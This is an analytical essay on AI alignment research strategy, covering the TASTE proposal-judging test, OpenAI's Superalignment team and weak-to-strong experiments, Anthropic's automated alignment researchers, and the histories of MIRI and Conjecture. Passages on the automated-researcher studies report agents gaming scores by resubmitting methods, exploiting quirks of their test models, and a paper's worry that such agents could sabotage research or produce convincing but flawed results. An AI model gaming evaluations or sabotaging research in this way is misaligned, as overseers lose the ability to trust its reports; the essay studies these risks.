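If good taste exists, we might expect good researchers to agree at least some of the time. TASTE, the experiment in which ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, is the most direct test of this in AI safety. Baig and colleagues built it to learn whether AI models could judge research as experienced people do.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, each for a project of about four months. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, including some of their own, and had the model write three new proposals for each. Four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

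Baig and colleagues turned the scores into a test for models by selecting pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. This left 92 pairs.

They then estimated how often other researchers would choose the same winner. For each proposal in a pair, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with the first researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the first researcher's choice 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues also report a more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement on that measure was 83%, but it covers only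 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same winner as the researchers 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. One reason was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite being instructed not to.

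The models that performed near chance included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Judging research may take experience that these models lack, or the researchers' choices may partly reflect the habits of ten particular people, which a model has no way to infer.

The 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research. People who trained in the same places and read the same papers can agree and all be wrong. If machine learning researchers had taken a similar test in 2005, they might well have agreed that a proposal on deep neural networks was the weaker one, and Hinton would have been marked wrong for preferring it.

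*TASTE* also measures agreement on cases chosen because they were clear. Across all judgements, researchers agreed no more often than chance would predict, even after the discussions (49%). The test was built from the strongly confident judgements, which made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. This filter makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers, but it removes most of the disagreements in which one person's unusual taste might matter. So the 77% does not show that researchers generally share a sense of what is good, or whether a researcher who disagrees will turn out to be right, as Hinton did about neural networks, or wrong, as Lenat did about Cyc.

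The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. More time might have helped them agree more, but it would not have settled arguments about what future AI systems will be like.

A test could use later results instead of opinions. *TastyBench* (2025) does this by asking models to predict how quickly papers will collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good taste. Citations also partly reflect fashion, so this test would also have marked down work on neural networks in 2005.

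### One person's control, or room for each researcher

Tacit judgement is a good reason not to make researchers justify every choice to a committee. Hinton couldn't have proved in 2005 that deep networks would work, and Sutskever is right that experiments can mislead. But if researchers can't fully explain their judgement, the people who appoint a leader can't fully check it. They have to go by reputation, which in 1984 would have favoured Lenat. Even success is limited evidence of good judgement, since Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists' greatest successes depended more on the luck of the project than on any lasting difference between scientists.

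The two projects were also organised differently. Lenat directed a large staff who all worked on his idea. Hinton led a loose group whose members had their own laboratories, and he could not make LeCun or Bengio adopt his methods. LeCun's type of network, with many improvements, won in 2012. The successful arrangement gave committed researchers time and money without giving any of them control over the rest, though two cases can't prove that it is better. Sutskever doubted that copies of himself would add much, because he would want colleagues who think differently.

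Judgement about where to start may also matter less when researchers can measure results quickly. In experiments at Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten well-understood alignment failures in small models. Giving the agents experienced researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, and their best methods beat those the researchers had developed. An organisation working on such problems can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, so it has little need for a leader who knows the answer in advance.

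The argument for trusting one person's judgement is therefore most plausible for slow problems with few early results, but people also get the least practice on those problems, and outsiders find it hardest to check their judgement. Putting one person in control beats spreading effort across several agendas only if that person picks much better than chance, by a factor of about two in the earlier model with b = 0.3. Nobody has shown that any alignment researcher can do this. Until someone does, tacit judgement is a good reason to give each good researcher several years and the freedom to ignore colleagues' doubts, but not to make those colleagues work on the same idea.

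## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the idea of a fair test

Before Sutskever founded his own company, he co-led OpenAI's bet on alignment, the Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team lasted about ten months and, according to people who knew its work, never got most of the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. Its history is therefore a good case for examining the claim that only full commitment gives an agenda a fair test.

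### The 2023 plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Companies were training chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once AI systems became much smarter than the people rating them.

The team planned to solve that problem indirectly, by building an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then using a great deal of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host described the aim as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher that could help solve the rest of the problem. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how models generalise from tasks that people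 can check to tasks that they can't. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and dedicated 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. The bet was large but did not commit most of OpenAI's resources, since the rest of the company would continue with its products and other safety work. To count as a success, the team's evidence and arguments would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI did not name any interim result that would count against the plan.

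### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023. Nobody can yet observe people supervising a superhuman AI, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied an analogy in which a small language model supervises a larger one. A larger model that only copied the smaller one would perform no better, but it may have already learned how to do the task in its earlier training. In that case, the smaller model's supervision only has to indicate roughly which task to do.

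For each task, they went through three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which is the student's improvement over its teacher divided by the largest improvement it could have made. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5.

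The students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. The worst results came from reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% on this task, which is discouraging because companies use reward models to align their chatbots.

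Burns and colleagues also tried some simple improvements. One rewarded the student during training for keeping to its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to use several models of increasing size, each teaching the next, but no method worked on every task.

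Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the analogy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may copy its human supervisors more easily than these students copied a small model. The students' training data also included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas no such text exists for superhuman work. Even in the experiment, when the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that the teacher has to be fairly good and the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

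### How the team ended

In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

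The promise was also vague. The same source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking the promise. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%.

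The team had also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted, as a member of OpenAI's board, to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever stopped directing the team. Five of Kahn's sources thought the compute shortage got worse after this, while another thought it had been just as bad from the start.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing.

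OpenAI still does alignment research. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee who said that the current alignment team is one of the company's largest research programmes and among the best supplied with compute. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is useful but doubts that it is a serious attempt to align superintelligence.

This partly supports the advocates' claim that an organisation with other priorities won't keep its promises to support a slow research agenda. The support is only partial because a struggle over who ran the company may have mattered as much as impatience. Whatever the reason, a researcher who joined the team in 2023 expecting four years of generous support would not have received it.

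### Why weak attempts teach so little

The team's closure is almost no evidence about whether its plan was sound, as a small example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 agendas are sound, meaning that they could work if someone pursued them properly, and the other 80 can't succeed. With full effort, a sound agenda succeeds 60% of the time, so 8 of the 20 fail, along with all 80 unsound ones. The chance that a failed agenda is sound is then 8 in 88, or about 9%, which is less than half the original 20%. With weak effort, a sound agenda succeeds only 10% of the time, so 18 of the 20 fail, and the chance that a failed agenda is sound is 18 in 98, or about 18%, which is barely below the original 20%.

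About nine weak failures would reduce the chance as much as one failure at full effort, and only if the attempts were independent. In practice, nine small teams would probably get stuck in the same place for the same reasons.

### Kuhn and Lakatos on persistence

Philosophers of science have also asked how long researchers should persist with an idea that isn't working. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, is best known for a 1962 book on scientific revolutions. He saw these revolutions as interruptions to long stable periods of "normal science", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*.

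Kuhn argued in an essay on the function of dogma, published the following year, that scientists benefit from being reluctant to question their basic theory. If they gave it up whenever an experiment went wrong, they would never do the detailed work that shows how much the theory can explain. Being committed to the theory also means they know exactly what to expect, so they can more easily notice when something is really wrong.

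But Kuhn was writing about fields whose members already share a theory with an impressive success behind it. Alignment researchers share no such theory, so his argument supports committing to an agenda that has already solved something important more strongly than it supports committing to one in the hope that it will.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish reasonable persistence from stubbornness. He thought that a research programme has a "hard core" of ideas its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions they change when a prediction fails. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but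 nobody ever found it.

Lakatos called a programme "progressive" if changes to its protective belt lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and "degenerating" if its members only explain away failures. The hard core of the Superalignment plan was the claim that AI systems could do alignment research that people have good reason to trust. The method of rewarding confident students belonged to the protective belt. If that method failed on reward modelling, the team could replace it, and the programme would still be progressive if the new method also worked on tasks nobody had tried. If the team had answered every failure by asking for a larger model, Lakatos would have called the programme degenerating.

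Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because such a programme can recover, as neural networks did. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, the standard could never give anyone a reason to stop. Lakatos answered that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record, but that foundations may refuse to pay for it. An alignment organisation that bets on a single agenda has to be both researcher and funder, since the people who believe in the agenda also decide whether to keep funding it.

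### Objections to the fair-test argument

Even after a full effort, failure does not prove that an agenda is unsound. In the example above, a failed agenda still has a 9% chance of being sound, and a second full attempt that also failed would reduce that only to about 4%. Few organisations could afford a second attempt after spending most of their money on the first.

Supporters of a failed agenda can also argue that it never got a full effort. If OpenAI had given the team 10% of its compute and the plan had failed, supporters could have blamed the missing 10%. If it had given 20%, they could have said the problem needed 40%. A fair test therefore requires people to agree beforehand how much effort is enough and when the attempt will end.

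We can sometimes learn more from a small early test than from a full attempt. Take the same 100 agendas, and suppose that 18 of the 20 sound ones would pass such a test, compared with 16 of the 80 unsound ones. Of the 66 agendas that fail, only two are sound, or 3%. Failing this test is stronger evidence against an agenda than failing after full effort, because a sound agenda would rarely fail it. Of the 34 that pass, 18 are sound, or 53%, so passing is a good reason to put more resources into an agenda.

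The weak-to-strong experiment was partly a test of this kind. If the students had merely copied their teachers' errors, one part of the plan would have looked much less promising. They did not, and the team learned this without the compute OpenAI had promised. The good results are weaker evidence than bad ones would have been, because the experiment may be easier than the real problem in some ways.

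Advocates can reply that a sound agenda may also fail a quick, small-scale test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents working on the weak-to-strong problem, provides evidence for both sides. The agents did better when they could run quick experiments first and commit to full training only if an idea held up. But Wen and colleagues also point out that a badly chosen training setting can make an idea look hopeless, and that methods using reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models but might work on larger ones. If only 6 of the 20 sound agendas would pass the early test, an agenda that fails it still has an 18% chance of being sound, the same as after a weak attempt. Someone who wants an organisation to commit fully because no such test exists should be able to explain why.

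Full commitment makes a failure more informative, but it also makes the people closest to the work less likely to admit failure, since their jobs and reputations depend on the agenda. They sometimes do, as MIRI did in 2020 when it gave up on its main research programme. OpenAI's idea that it had to convince the wider community was a sensible safeguard, but an organisation would also need outsiders to decide when an agenda has failed.

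### Later tests at Anthropic

Work on the Superalignment plan continued after the team ended. Within weeks of resigning, Leike joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). In 2026, he and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the experiment at OpenAI, were among the researchers who tried to automate some of this work.

In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chatbot answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet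 4, using Anthropic's production systems, they found no significant improvement. Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they work with.

Variety helped even within one narrow problem. The agents did much better when each started from a different, loosely described direction. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still got almost three times the human score.

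Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tested them. Each trial took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The agents saw their scores on three to five public tests and kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger one.

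Anthropic reports that, across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows that a cheap, fast search can beat a single expert proposal, but not that the agents have better ideas.

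One smaller trial came closer to OpenAI's 2023 plan for each AI system to help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had completed only part of its alignment training. Sonnet's work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

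These results make one premise of the 2023 plan much more believable, because they show AI systems doing useful alignment research within the four years OpenAI had allowed. But people had chosen the problems and supplied a way to score the answers. OpenAI's plan was meant for problems whose answers people can't reliably judge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such research. They also did not test whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning.

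*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and three co-authors, explains why this gap matters. An automated researcher might sabotage the work, or it might fail to find a solution, in which case its developers would at least know that they had failed. The paper's main concern is research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe system.

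That possibility also weakens the fair-test argument, which assumes that only a sound agenda can succeed. Suppose that, with full effort, 12 of the 80 unsound agendas would produce mistaken evidence of success that still met OpenAI's criterion of convincing the experts. Since 12 sound agendas would also meet it, an agenda that appeared to have succeeded would have only a 50% chance of being sound.

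Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They usually revealed the cheating in their written reasoning, but a more capable system trying to hide it might not.

The later results also do not show that the original team would have succeeded if OpenAI had kept its promise. The 2026 experiments used little computing power per trial, but they relied on AI agents far more capable than anything available in 2023. Even with its full 20%, the team might have spent four years waiting for better models. Failure would then have been evidence that it had started too early, not that the plan was wrong. The plan made progress because some of the team's members kept working on it at another company, where it was one of several alignment agendas.

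## MIRI's research programme of 2017 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was funded by grants and donations. It had no products, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete with the company's products for computing power. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's largest effort was a search for a new way to build AI that people could understand and align more easily than neural networks.

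Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000. At first they wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

In 2014 MIRI published a mathematical research agenda called Agent Foundations. Ordinary theories of decision-making treat an agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have parts that work against each other. Its researchers wanted a theory that covered such "embedded" agents. One result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

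### Why MIRI wanted new foundations

In *2018 update: our new research directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained the beliefs behind the bet. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the networks' connections step by step to reduce errors, and they can do this without understanding what the networks have learned. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. An AI trained for one goal might likewise end up pursuing something else that had merely coincided with that goal during training. Soares expected systems built this way to remain too opaque to align, even if researchers made current systems much more robust.

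He also thought that researchers lacked the concepts to state the problem precisely. He called the remedy "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, Soares was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he could think about infinity clearly, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a goal were about as poorly understood as infinity once was.

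The value of MIRI's bet depended on other people's decisions as well as on its own research. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that its research was meant to steer developers towards types of AI that they could align. For a good outcome, a developer would then have to use such an approach, keep its work secure, care about the common good, and be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

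### The new directions

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) somewhat sooner, although they still thought it could easily arrive after 2035. They planned to spend the year exploring some very preliminary ideas and to decide in the autumn how much more work to put into them. The ideas came independently from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had been working on a forerunner since about 2015.

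MIRI never planned to release the technical details soon, but Soares described three themes:

- Researchers looked for a replacement for gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as easy to use.
- They tried to make parts of an AI's thinking very easy to inspect, without going back to purely hand-written rules of the kind Lenat used in Cyc.
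- They ran experiments on alignment problems that were deeper than any that people had yet studied in software.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his part of the private research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing them.

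The programme began as a way to diversify, because MIRI had wanted since 2015 to run several lines of research once it could afford a larger team. It soon became the largest line, partly because it could use good software engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that Agent Foundations needed. MIRI told donors in 2017 that it expected the value of extra money to grow roughly in proportion to the number of researchers it could hire. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a b close to 1, which would be high enough to favour a single bet.

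Soares warned that most outsiders would see the work as only of academic interest. The researchers' progress consisted of becoming less confused, and they had few demonstrations to prove it. He cited logical induction and other earlier results as evidence that MIRI was good at this kind of research, and wrote that nobody there expected the new work to die soon.

### Why MIRI kept its results private

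In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

One reason was that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which ones would. He illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding error in a calculation could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. If a theory of alignment turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing it might do harm.

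Soares and other researchers noticed that this worry also made them avoid thinking about ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Privacy also saved them time explaining and defending half-formed ideas to a wide audience. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a sympathetic response, found the policy sensible because it protected the researchers' focus.

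Soares did not think outsiders would lose much if MIRI kept its research private. He thought the research was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, hundreds of pages of discoveries that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, and if Faraday had kept his notes private, someone else would have had to repeat much of his work.

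MIRI acknowledged that it expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and judge researchers, get criticism and advice from outside, and raise money. It still expected the research to go faster overall.

The effect on donations is hard to measure. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, the annual appeal raised about $601,000, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017, and missed its $1 million target. Several donors had said they disagreed with the secrecy or could not judge MIRI without more published research. MIRI also listed other possible causes, including a change in tax law and a fall in the value of cryptocurrency, whose earlier gains had made some supporters rich.

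Large funders more than made up for the shortfall. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a two-year grant of $2.65 million, recommended three months after MIRI announced the policy. Open Philanthropy provided a little over a quarter of the money MIRI raised in 2018 and about two-thirds in 2020. An organisation that keeps its results private can therefore raise money if a large funder trusts it, but it then depends heavily on that funder's judgement.

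### Growth and public work

MIRI grew quickly while its leaders became less satisfied with the new research.

| Year | Total spending | Research team | Leaders' view of the new directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | About 11 at the end of the year | Promising but very preliminary |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Three more people | Significant progress, though much slower than they wanted |
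| 2019 | About $6 million | 20, including one due to start in February 2020 | Steady progress, but slower than expected |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | At its largest | Limited progress |

MIRI spent roughly $20 million on all its activities over the four years. If returns had been proportional to staff, progress should have sped up as the team almost doubled. Comments by MIRI's leaders suggest that progress did not speed up, although the problems may also have become harder.

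The Agent Foundations researchers continued to publish. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski brought the group's research problems together in *Embedded Agency*. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained systems that develop goals of their own. In 2020 Garrabrant proposed a new mathematical description of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right. MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

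Privacy also ended MIRI's practice of predicting, on a five-point scale, how much progress it would publish in each area and then scoring the results. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that Garrabrant had scored two of the five areas as he predicted and the other three lower. More of the research had stayed private than he expected. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because nobody could predict how much it would disclose that year. Outsiders therefore lost one of the few ways they had to check its researchers' judgement.

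In December 2019 Soares felt that he was becoming less confused every week. As an example, he said he had discovered that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated (MIRI, 2019). He was disappointed that so much time had gone into clarifying his own ideas, but expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

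### How the programme ended

A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement in which Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

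MIRI stopped the programme partly because progress was too slow. The researchers believed they were working to a deadline, because an alignment method would be of little use if it arrived after the first AGI. Soares thought they should drop work that was going too slowly to meet that deadline and look for something with a real chance of success.

The pandemic may have helped MIRI decide to end the 2017 programme. Many of the researchers had moved to quieter places and were living and working together in small groups. MIRI found that they tested their most important doubts sooner and changed direction more often, and it counted ending the programme as the biggest such change.

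Some staff left for other work. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or moved on to new experiments. The leaders considered committing to an entirely new approach if they could find a good one, or reusing parts of the old theory in a different form. They also considered hosting a more diverse set of projects at MIRI, because they were now less sure which approach was best. They still thought most other people's agendas would fail, so they did not mean to adopt those.

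For the next two years MIRI supported its older research programmes on a smaller scale and did not commit fully to any of them. One employee argued that hundreds of people should try hundreds of approaches, and that much of the field should then move to whichever worked best. They still wanted individual researchers to make bets that were unlikely to succeed, provided success would really help. This is close to Kitcher's view that stubborn researchers are most useful when they are stubborn about different things.

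### From research to policy

Having found no new technical bet, MIRI's leaders began to put policy and public communication first in 2023, and explained the change early in 2024. They had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. One contributor to the announcement dissented, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

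MIRI (2024) announced in June 2024 that the Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results from this kind of work in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that taking part in this decision, and then looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

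A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter argued that MIRI had good reason to keep supporting alignment research, because a pause in AI development is useful only if someone uses the extra time to work on the problems that made it necessary. MIRI could reply that without a halt the research would not be finished in time. In its December update, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research across the field, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster.

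By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and did little technical alignment research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend $7.1 million that year, almost as much as when its research team was at its largest. Soares and Yudkowsky had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book on the danger of superintelligence. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes the book as the point at which Soares gave up on a technical solution. He told the magazine that the United States and China should monitor advanced AI chips the way governments monitor nuclear material.

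In 2026 MIRI started a news channel about AI (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026), and its Technical Governance Team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The team's *MIRI TGT Blog* has recently covered how governments could verify what companies use their computing power for.

### What the bet shows about commitment

MIRI had several things that advocates of commitment ask for. It was independent, had money until the end, and had leaders who were working on their own ideas. They also had plenty of conviction. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares stopped saving for retirement about ten years ago because he expects AI to kill everyone.

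MIRI's leaders stopped the programme while the institute was spending more than ever and its main funder was still paying. This counts against the fear that people who have bet on an agenda will never admit that it is failing. Stopping was probably easier because MIRI had other research under way, so ending the programme did not mean closing the institute.

The result is less encouraging for the argument from patience. The programme lasted less than four years, shorter than a single Howard Hughes appointment, and no company or impatient funder forced it to end. MIRI gave up because it thought powerful AI might arrive too soon. Someone who commits to a slow agenda because alignment is urgent has the same problem, since urgency is also a reason to drop slow work. Mervin Kelly could wait almost thirty years for electronic telephone switching because a late solution was still worth having.

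The case also shows that theoretical work is hard to judge, even for insiders. In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, and in 2019 Soares expected exciting results before long. He was wrong both times, even though he saw all the private work. An employee who discussed MIRI's record in 2025 thought its estimates of whether projects would succeed had been fairly accurate, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the estimates. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which they didn't name, was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

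The secrecy harmed outsiders most after the programme failed. Soares's three possible explanations for the failure each imply a different next step. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team should try again. If the problem was too hard for a team of that size, a larger one might succeed. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the work. Without the technical details, other researchers can't tell which explanation is true, and they could spend years on the same idea and fail for the same reason.

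MIRI's worry about helping people build more powerful AI may have been a good reason not to publish everything. But Soares had mentioned in 2018 that MIRI could share findings selectively with other safety groups that also kept their work private. Even a few outside readers could have examined why the programme failed.

The same leaders also gave up on Agent Foundations, for much the same reason. Its researchers had published much of their work, so when MIRI let them go they could continue it elsewhere, and others could build on it or explain why it was mistaken.

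## Conjecture: from many short bets to one

MIRI stayed with its main bet for almost four years, whereas Conjecture, a London company, began with several much shorter bets and settled on a single agenda within its first year. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Many of the early staff came from EleutherAI, an online group that had built some of the first open-source large language models. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from technology investors, including Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI. By mid-2023 it had at least 22 employees.

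### The first eight months

A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to understand. Conjecture's interpretability team proposed studying "polytopes" instead of neurons. A polytope is a region in the space of a network's possible internal states within which the network behaves in a simple, linear way. The team found that unrelated meanings were less mixed together in polytopes than in neurons.

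Other staff worked on a theory of language models. Their best-known essay described a model like GPT-3 as a simulator, which can produce many characters depending on the prompt. A third team, led by Adam Shimi, used the history and philosophy of science to study why alignment is hard and how researchers might make progress anyway. Conjecture also built its own software for running large models and adopted a binding policy for keeping findings secret if they could help others build dangerous AI.

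In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Nobody could yet use polytopes to interpret networks better. The simulator essay was popular, but experienced researchers who already had good intuitions about language models did not find it helpful. Shimi's team had mostly described the hard problem without solving any of it. Other organisations praised the secrecy policy, but none had publicly adopted one like it.

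The founders were looking for results that obviously worked, which is a very high standard for eight months. Shockley's group at Bell Labs would not have met it in that time either. The founders, however, thought they had spent too long on each project, polishing the polytope paper and the simulator essay for months, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They switched to much quicker cycles of experiments, and reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six.

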